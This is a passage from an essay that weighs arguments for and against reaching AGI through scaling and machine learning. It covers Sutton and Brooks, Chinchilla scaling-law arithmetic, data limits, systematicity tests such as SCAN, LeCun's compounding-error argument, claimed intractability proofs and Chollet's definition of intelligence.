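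Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, takes his examples from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced designed ones, as in the ImageNet contest. Sutton thinks the pattern holds because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should therefore build in only the methods that can discover this complexity.

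Chess supports less of this argument than it seems to. The 1997 program used little learning, and people wrote its search procedure, so the match is evidence against hand-coded chess knowledge but not evidence that learning is enough. Sutton also chose only fields in which general methods had already won, which excluded any field where they were still losing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but had moved it elsewhere. The image-recognition networks of the time used convolution, a structure people had designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. They lacked colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person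 would do, because stop signs are red. Brooks said that fixing this by collecting and labelling more pictures would build in knowledge just as much as programming a stage for colour would. He wanted to count everything a solution uses, including people, money and electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

Brooks's example of convolution has aged badly. In 2020, Gwern could already point to transformers that were competitive on images using the same simple design that works for text. Brooks's wider point has held up much better. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) accepts that scaling works, but describes how it takes careful engineering and has many pitfalls, and gives this as the reason the field didn't discover it sooner.

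Even so, Brooks's reply doesn't refute claims 2 and 3, because a network can take a thousand engineers to train and still contain no hand-built reasoner. His reply undermines the separate idea that AGI will arrive more or less automatically as chips improve.

### Prediction as a way to learn about the world

1. People write about a world of causes, objects, motives and sums, so what they write depends on these things.
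2. Nobody can predict such text as well as possible without taking them into account.
3. Training pushes a large enough network, with enough data, towards the best possible prediction.
4. So training will produce a network that models the world, at least as far as the text depends on it.

Gwern works through this argument in detail in his essay, measuring a model's error in bits per character. A model that assigns equal probability to 256 possible next characters has an error of 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. Reducing the error by one bit is like halving the number of candidates.

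| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough order to write that Jefferson was president after Washington |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for human performance |

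The later lessons a language model learns reduce its prediction error very little. For example, a model may have to predict whether "he" or "she" follows "Janelle ate some ice cream because". Always choosing the right pronoun, instead of guessing, lowers its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story has died lowers it even less. Gwern concludes that a model needs most of what people call intelligence to eliminate the last fractions of a bit of error.

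He also argues that a network wouldn't simply memorise everything. It could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure, but the internet contains far more sums than that, so the most compact way to predict them all is to add.

Patel's Believer says that training a model on computer code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language, which is some evidence that models learn things this general. The Skeptic answers that the training procedure made the discovery and the model only stores the result, and that storing more knowledge doesn't make a model more intelligent, just as a modern student isn't more intelligent than Plato for knowing more biology. This objection is serious if intelligence means the ability to acquire new skills, but much weaker if AGI only has to do the work.

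Sutton told Patel that an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The difference isn't as sharp as he suggested, because people write a lot about what happened, and a model that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer will be bad at predicting what they write. But this argument gives no reason to expect a text model to learn what people leave out.

Gwern never found the argument convincing by itself. He compared it to a magic trick, since some algorithms are intelligent in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that success at unlimited scale is no help unless one knows when an affordable increase in size gets close enough. Enthusiasts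 expected the next increase to work mainly because the last one had.

### Scaling laws

The scaling laws are the believers' best answer, because they turn "the last one worked" into a measured curve:

1. A language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computation grow.
2. The curve will continue.
3. Lower error brings greater general ability.
4. So enough scale will bring AGI.

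Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
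- N is the number of parameters, mostly the model's adjustable weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink.

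The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens need 100 times the computation. This increase reduces the two penalties to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss from 1.94 to about 1.81. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% (e^−1.94). At 1.81 this rises to 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18%. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore closes about half the gap between the model and a perfect predictor.

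Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which meant that the big models of the day were too large for their training data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

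Their constants were somewhat wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the published constants less accurate. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

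With the corrected constants, the losses in the example are about 1.97 and 1.89. The floor, E, is also higher, so Chinchilla's loss was only 0.16 above that of perfect prediction, instead of 0.25. The exact value of E is therefore unreliable, but later work has supported the general pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice to increase model size and training text together.

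The regularity also depends on the dataset and method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that one 2022 analysis put the best model size for Gopher's computing budget at 40 billion parameters, while another, which used a different dataset and method, put it at 73 billion. The fitting error probably explains some of that gap. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide scarce computation between model size and data. They are very good for that purpose, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

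### Why lower loss doesn't establish general ability

The step from lower error to general ability is the weakest part of the argument. Loss measures average error across all kinds of text. One model might lower it by learning more dates and stock phrases, and another by learning to follow a line of reasoning, but the formula gives the same loss for both.

Gwern thought it would be hard to deny understanding to a model that predicted text as well as a person does on every string. Patel's Skeptic remarks that models were already better than people at predicting the next token. That was in 2023, when they were plainly worse than people at most jobs. But a model can predict better on average because it knows more trivia, and still do worse on the few passages that require thought. Gwern's condition may therefore be a good one, though average loss can't show whether a model has met it.

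Gwern was candid about this. He asked what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and answered that he didn't know, and didn't know of anybody who did. (He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-log units. In the same units, the fall was about a quarter.)

The Believer tries to link lower loss to greater ability by citing benchmarks, since scores on tests such as MMLU rose with scale. The Skeptic replies that many of the questions are trivia, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. That was a fair complaint about the tests of 2023. Scores on harder tests have since risen steeply, which is direct evidence about ability, but the scaling law for loss adds little to that evidence.

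### The data shortage

Under the formula, increasing model size alone can also reduce the loss only so far. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty vanishes as N grows toward infinity, but the data penalty remains, so the loss never falls below about 1.85. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text lowers it to 1.81.

The Skeptic's first objection in Patel's dialogue is that good text was about to run out. By a rough extrapolation, an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which the Skeptic thinks is 100,000 times more than exist. Small improvements in efficiency can't make up the difference.

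The Believer would find it astonishing if only the size of the internet kept a simple program from becoming a human-level mind. The Believer also argues that models could make their own data. Once a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, developers can reward those successes until it solves the problem 10% of the time, then 90%, and then move on to harder problems. The Skeptic doubts this because a program that plays Go against itself can be trained on who won, but new reasoning has no such clear result. The Skeptic also says nobody had shown that reinforcement learning gave a model abilities it didn't already have.

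Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that LLMs and anything roughly like them would fail. He wasn't endorsing claim 1, since the 70% includes better algorithms. He also thought the models would be in deep trouble if synthetic data (training data generated by models) didn't work.

Text has since become harder to get. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, and that Reddit earns around $60 million a year from licensing its discussions. Companies have still found more text than the Skeptic expected. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay by Patel, puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The upper end of that range is several hundred times smaller than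 6 × 10¹⁷, so the Skeptic was right that text alone wouldn't fill the gap.

### What companies did instead

Companies found other ways to spend computation. One is to train models on synthetic data that has been checked. A model can write many mathematics problems and solutions, and a program keeps only the correct ones, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Exame cites Oxford researchers who found that models trained on AI-generated text can get steadily worse as errors accumulate, a problem known as model collapse. A reliable check is essential because it removes many of those errors before the next model learns from them.

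Patel's essay describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a way of generating synthetic data, because the checker picks out the good attempts for the model to learn from. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If its chance of success is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/100 and 100 attempts, this is 63%. With p = 1/1,000,000, it is only 0.01%, so there is almost nothing to reward. Pre-training on text still matters because it raises p to a useful level.

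Developers also let models use more computation when they answer. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning and start again when an approach fails, or it may produce many answers and choose one. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and a checker can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 89%. Without a checker, the model has to choose among its own attempts, and the gain may be much smaller.

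The Believer has done better than the Skeptic on this point. In September 2025, Patel reminded Sutton that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reinforcement learning may only make rare successes common, but going from one success in a hundred attempts to ninety is a large gain in ability for anyone who relies on the model.

### Do these methods extend the scaling argument or replace it?

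Reinforcement learning and trying many answers extend Sutton's argument, at least in its broad form. The first is learning and the second is a kind of search, and he named learning and search as the two methods able to use ever more computation. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers neither, because it has no term for rewards or for time spent on an answer. A believer who now says that scaling will continue is therefore relying on new curves, which need their own evidence. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever says companies may already use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though his source was "what people say on Twitter".

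Even pre-training has improved in ways that the formula leaves out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of what Chinchilla needed, so the ratio may be different for leading models. Still, data quality seems to have mattered a great deal, and D measures only the number of tokens.

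Much of that quality comes from people, which is Brooks's point again. Patel's essay describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by hiring experts to write examples and grading rules, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, expects the laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on it, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He argues that most work depends too much on context for anyone to turn it into graded exercises. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. A program can check a proof in seconds, but the result of a business decision may take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision.

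Sutton expects trouble for a related reason. He told Patel that researchers can start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because they get locked into the human knowledge. He dismissed the Olympiad result as a special case, arguing that a program can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

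It therefore matters whether practice on checkable tasks also improves work that nobody can check. If it does, companies can train on mathematics and code and get many other skills as well, as the scaling argument predicts. If it doesn't, they'll have to buy or build separate training data for each skill, and the method will look much less general. The evidence so far is mixed. In the same article in The Decoder, the Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt described a pessimistic view in which models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics, while the quality of their writing and their simple logic have stalled or got worse. He put his confidence in this view at only about 40%.

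## Are there abilities that learning from data cannot produce?

A disbeliever can accept every scaling curve and still expect progress to stop short of AGI, because they think learning from data can't produce some ability that general intelligence requires. The perceptron shows that such limits can exist. No weights allow it to control the hall lamp, so no amount of training can teach it to.

Few of today's objections claim that a network could not represent an ability at all. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network with a single middle layer can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Suitable weights therefore exist for a great many abilities, but the theorems don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them from a practical amount of data. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026)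 sorts the best-known objections to language models by the limit they assert, and a surprisingly large number concern this gap between what a network could represent and what it will learn.

A limit on learning can disappear when researchers change the architecture or the training, or add data. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and any other model trained purely on text. Guerzhoy points to GPT-3, released the same year, as a counterexample. Bender and Koller also argued that text alone can't teach meaning. This claim is harder to test, because a machine might do all of a person's work without understanding it in their sense. That argument refutes none of the five claims unless AGI requires understanding as well as performance.

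### Systematic reasoning

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in their 1988 attack on neural networks. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, which the mind combines by rules, as a logician combines symbols. A mind that can build the first thought therefore has everything it needs to build the second. A network, by contrast, could learn to handle one sentence and not the other, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why people who understand one always understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that somebody could wire a network to manipulate symbols, and answered that such a network would merely be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

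This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but a much smaller one for a forecast about machines. If gradient descent produces a symbol system by itself, claim 2 (that deep learning will suffice) and claim 3 (that some form of machine learning will) can still be true, whatever the result is called. The objection counts against them only if we also assume that learning won't produce such a system.

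Gary Marcus has argued for that premise since the 1990s. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning, and *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) returned to one of his old experiments, in which a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, such as 0110 and 1010. Given 1111, a person would answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110.

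The mistake comes from the training rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the input that passes through that weight. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input is always 0 and the weights leading out of it never change from their starting values. Meanwhile, the last output unit learns to output 0 every time.

The rules "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the network's examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they treat each digit as a variable, a slot that could hold anything. A learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data is called its inductive bias. A network that used the same weights at every position would have a better bias for this task, because whatever it learned about the first three digits would also apply to the fourth. Convolution shares weights across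 positions, and so does much of the transformer. The copying experiment is therefore good evidence against one old architecture, but it doesn't refute any of the five claims.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a larger test in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network had to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before the transformer, from scratch on part of the set and tested them on the rest.

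| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks did well on "turn left" because the same action also occurred in the training answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the action for "jump" did not. Lake and Baroni pointed out that a person who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

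Five years later, in Nature, the same two researchers reported that a standard transformer could pass the "jump" test with under 1% errors. They had changed the training to use 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language, in which the network saw a few worked examples and then had to carry out new instructions. A word like "fep" meant something different in each episode, so memorising it was useless, and the network could do well only by learning to work out what words mean and combine them. Lake and Baroni also gave 25 people a similar task with 14 examples. People gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network still failed completely on SCAN's length test.

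So an ordinary network can learn to be systematic, which removes the main reason for thinking that the objection refutes claim 2. However, two researchers who knew what they wanted the network to learn had to write the episodes, so Rodney Brooks's complaint about human ingenuity applies here too. LLMs aren't trained on such episodes, although ordinary text often introduces new names and then uses them in new sentences.

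LLMs later passed the length test. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3, showing it how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve them in order. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, compared with 16% on the length test when the examples only showed step-by-step reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the scores alone would be, because people had written the decomposition into the prompt and SCAN had been public for years. It still shows that the limit found in 2018 was specific to certain networks and training.

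### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper about models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They tested these models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

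On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain difficulty both scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution takes 11. The Apple team suspected that the river-crossing puzzle was rarer on the internet, which would fit memorising better than reasoning.

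Part of this was bad design. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that some of the river crossings had no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also objected that long answers would exceed the models' output limit. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need roughly 330,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks.

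The output limit can't explain every failure, because the models were already failing at the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs only about 10,000 tokens. A rerun by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025 partly supports both sides. When the river-crossing puzzles were restricted to solvable ones, the models solved them with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

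Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the exact number of disks matters little now. The paper's argument was against claim 1, that larger versions of today's LLMs will suffice. It doesn't apply to claim 2, and it works against claim 1 only if an AGI must work through a thousand moves itself instead of writing a program to do so.

### Compounding errors

A model that slips once in a thousand moves would also seem to collapse as the puzzle grew, without any change in how it reasons. Yann LeCun has turned this kind of arithmetic into a general argument against LLMs. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that n steps all go right is

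P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong and that only a major redesign could fix this.

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi with e = 0.001, the formula gives 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. That looks like a sudden collapse. (It doesn't explain why the models gave up early.)

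The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a mistake is permanent. People also make a mistake every few hundred words, and they finish books because they go back and correct them. Suppose a system that has gone wrong notices and repairs the problem with probability r at each step. In the long run, the share of steps at which it is on track is

r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is about 95%, and it stays there however long the task gets. LeCun's formula is the special case where r = 0.

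Models can learn to re-examine their own reasoning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero, which it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers, began to go back and check earlier steps. Some researchers replied that the underlying model already did this occasionally, but even if it did, the model did not have to be redesigned.

Outside software can also catch errors. It can ask the model for the next step several times and accept an answer once it is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the wrong step is

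1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3 that is about one in a million, and it takes little more than three votes per step. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a scheme like this with a small model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without error. Their software split the task into single moves and supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that errors need not accumulate, but it doesn't show that an LLM could have organised the work by itself.

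Compounding errors are still a problem when nobody can detect or undo them. An agent that has sent money to the wrong account can't get it back by rereading its work. Taking a vote among several answers doesn't help either if the model misread the question, because it will probably misread it the same way each time. LeCun's argument would refute claim 1 if LLMs had no way to notice errors, but they have several, and how well these work has to be measured. His argument isn't an objection to claim 2, which he accepts.

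### From text to the senses

LeCun has a separate argument that would survive even if LLMs never made a slip. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, as Dina reports, he argued that looking at the world teaches a child more about it than all online text teaches the largest chatbot. He has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which makes

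16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs when he made the estimate. Comparing amounts of data is a poor way to measure what anyone learns, because most of what the eye takes in barely changes from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth also learn how the world works, though they still have touch and hearing.

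LeCun's better point is that predicting text and predicting sensory input are different problems. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. The simplest alternative is to predict one frame and penalise the squared error, which gives bad results when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0, where the ball never goes. In a video, averaging the possible outcomes like this produces a blur. LeCun therefore proposes predicting abstract summaries, which can leave out unpredictable details.

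Diffusion models avoid the blur in a different way. They start from noise and remove it gradually, learning to produce one plausible outcome at a time instead of the average of them all, so their videos are sharp. A sharp video can still show unrealistic physics, and LeCun may be right that his method would learn more from the same footage. But the trouble with continuous data is not in itself a barrier to deep learning.

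Researchers can test directly whether learning from text helps with sensory tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on robot data, with the robot's movements written as strings of numbers. The result, RT-2, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the web training. This is evidence of transfer, but the web training helped the robot choose how to use movements it had already practised and did not teach it new ones. That is roughly what one would expect if text and pictures carry a lot of knowledge about objects but little about how to handle them.

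Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's position as a claim about learnability, because a large network could represent a world model and the question is whether training on text alone will produce one. If it will not, claim 1 fails, at least for definitions of AGI that include physical work, but claim 2 is unaffected.

### Many shallow rules

A schoolchild might know that anything times 0 is 0, that anything times 1 stays the same, and that 11 times a single digit is that digit written twice. With enough such rules, the child could do quite well on a test without knowing how to multiply. Perhaps an LLM is like this child, but with vastly more rules.

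A large language model can't be a plain lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, and the leading models train on roughly 10¹⁴ tokens, so nearly every long passage is new to them. But a system could generalise a little from each of millions of patterns and still fail on problems that differ from all of them. Its scores would improve smoothly with more data, as in the curves that believers cite.

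Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, cites DeepMind's AlphaStar, a deep network that learned the video game StarCraft II well enough to beat professionals. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Even weak human players have no difficulty with a new map. DeepMind later covered all three races by training a separate agent for each. Sublime concludes that deep networks in general are a poor basis for AGI, which would refute claim 2. One game-playing system is weak evidence for that, since nobody had trained AlphaStar on a wide range of games and maps.

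The problem goes well beyond games. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites work in which models answered new examples perfectly when these came from the same distribution as the training data, but fell to chance on examples from another distribution, even though nobody had picked it to trick them. The paper concludes that general intelligence needs exact learning, meaning that the system gets a rule right in every case, not just in most of the cases it is likely to meet. That seems too strict, because the field defines AGI by comparison with people, and the people in Lake and Baroni's experiment missed the systematic answer about one time in five.

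We can test all these arguments by asking whether they would also rule out people. Most people can learn chess from its rules, but they couldn't work out how a protein folds from a description of the chemistry. They find their way around a building easily but would be lost in ten dimensions, and nobody infers from this that they have merely memorised three dimensions and don't really understand space. Patchy performance alone shouldn't disqualify a machine either.

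A sceptic can fairly answer that brains probably don't learn by gradient descent, so their inductive biases may differ from those of deep learning. But this only shows that a difference is possible. Nobody knows the brain's learning procedure well enough to say which general principle, if any, deep learning lacks.

Other forms of machine learning have a much stronger bias towards simple rules. The feature in Microsoft Excel that fills in a column after a few examples searches for a short program that fits them, and often needs only two or three. Such searches take an impractical amount of computation for messier problems, such as recognising a cat. But a proof that deep networks learn only shallow rules wouldn't apply to these methods, which is a reason to keep claim 3 separate from claim 2.

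### The claimed proof that AGI is intractable

Believers can reply to each of these objections that a better method might overcome it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no method will work. It accepts that the mind could be a computer program, but argues that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time.

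They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation s and what a person does in it, with no errors in the data. She may use any learning method, including ones that don't exist yet. Her program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
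- |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random choice from B would look human.
- n is the length of the description of the situation.
- ε(n) is the margin by which she must beat chance. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would pass as human, for example, she needs to be right only slightly more than 1% of the time. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. "Intractable" means that no method can do this in a time that grows like n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

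The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program is guaranteed to get every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing, and the problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
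2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist, and if it doesn't, none does.
5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, and therefore she has no such method.

The mistake is in step 2. Her method has to work on human behaviour, but the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble anything a person would do. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds that the formal proof requires a method that works for any distribution a fast program can generate. That includes the output of cryptographic functions, which people design so that nobody can work out the rule from examples. The theorem therefore shows that no learner can learn everything, which computer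 scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned, just as the general intractability of sudokus of unlimited size doesn't stop people from solving ordinary ones.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can learn. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels of ImageNet photographs", yet AlexNet learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether a picture is lighter or darker than medium grey is intractable.

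Ordinary language models also make the conclusion hard to believe. If the text so far is a situation and the next word is what a person did, LLMs predict what the person did far better than chance, even after thousands of words. No finite experiment can strictly refute a theorem about unlimited n. But van Rooij and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that today's systems fail even the very low standard they set, and for text this looks plainly false.

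People can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, so one might try to repair the proof by arguing that their behaviour contains patterns no learner could find. Guerzhoy replies that people carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and that the task may be much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the task can become unreasonable. An AGI has to be able to use a codebook it is given, but it doesn't need to predict what a person will write with a secret one, which nobody could do.

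Guerzhoy later added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if producing them were intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened or the standard assumptions of computer science are wrong. This is less convincing as a reply to the theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour, but it does make it harder to believe that every way of building a mind is intractable.

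Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves human behaviour is learnable. The journal that published the original proof has since published his rebuttal. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but they don't address his objection. If the proof had worked, it would have refuted claims 1, 2 and 3. It would also have counted against claim 4, which adds designed parts to the learned ones, because van Rooij and colleagues say the result also rules out building a mind piece by piece.

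### Could mathematics itself be the limit?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold claim 5 because they think mathematics can't adequately model the systems that AGI would require. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending their position, addresses the obvious objection that a computer could do whatever a brain does, since brains are physical and a computer can simulate any physical system.

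They have a point about the universal approximation theorems, which the other side often cites. The theorems apply to functions that somebody has already specified, and it isn't obvious that everything a living brain does over a lifetime amounts to such a function. So the theorems don't settle whether a computer could copy a brain.

But an AGI may not have to copy a brain. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, examined about 200 million positions a second, as Sublime describes, and nobody had to model Kasparov's brain to build it. Chess is much narrower than the work people do, so Deep Blue doesn't prove Landgrebe and Smith wrong. It does show that being unable to model the brain doesn't by itself mean that no machine can do what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that some intellectual work can only be done by a system too complex to model, and not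 just that the brain, the only known example of general intelligence, is such a system.

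## Can a system be general if it learns slowly and stops learning?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could not have learned draughts. François Chollet would say that its chess shows little intelligence, because its builders had done the learning. Critics say something similar about LLMs, but often treat two complaints as one, that models need far more examples than people do and that they stop learning when their training ends. A system could have one fault without the other, for instance if it never stopped learning but learned very slowly.

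### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, since a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system that reaches the required skill at a task earns

credit = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

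- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't give away.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started on the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. A learner that has to meet the same point ten times pays for it ten times.

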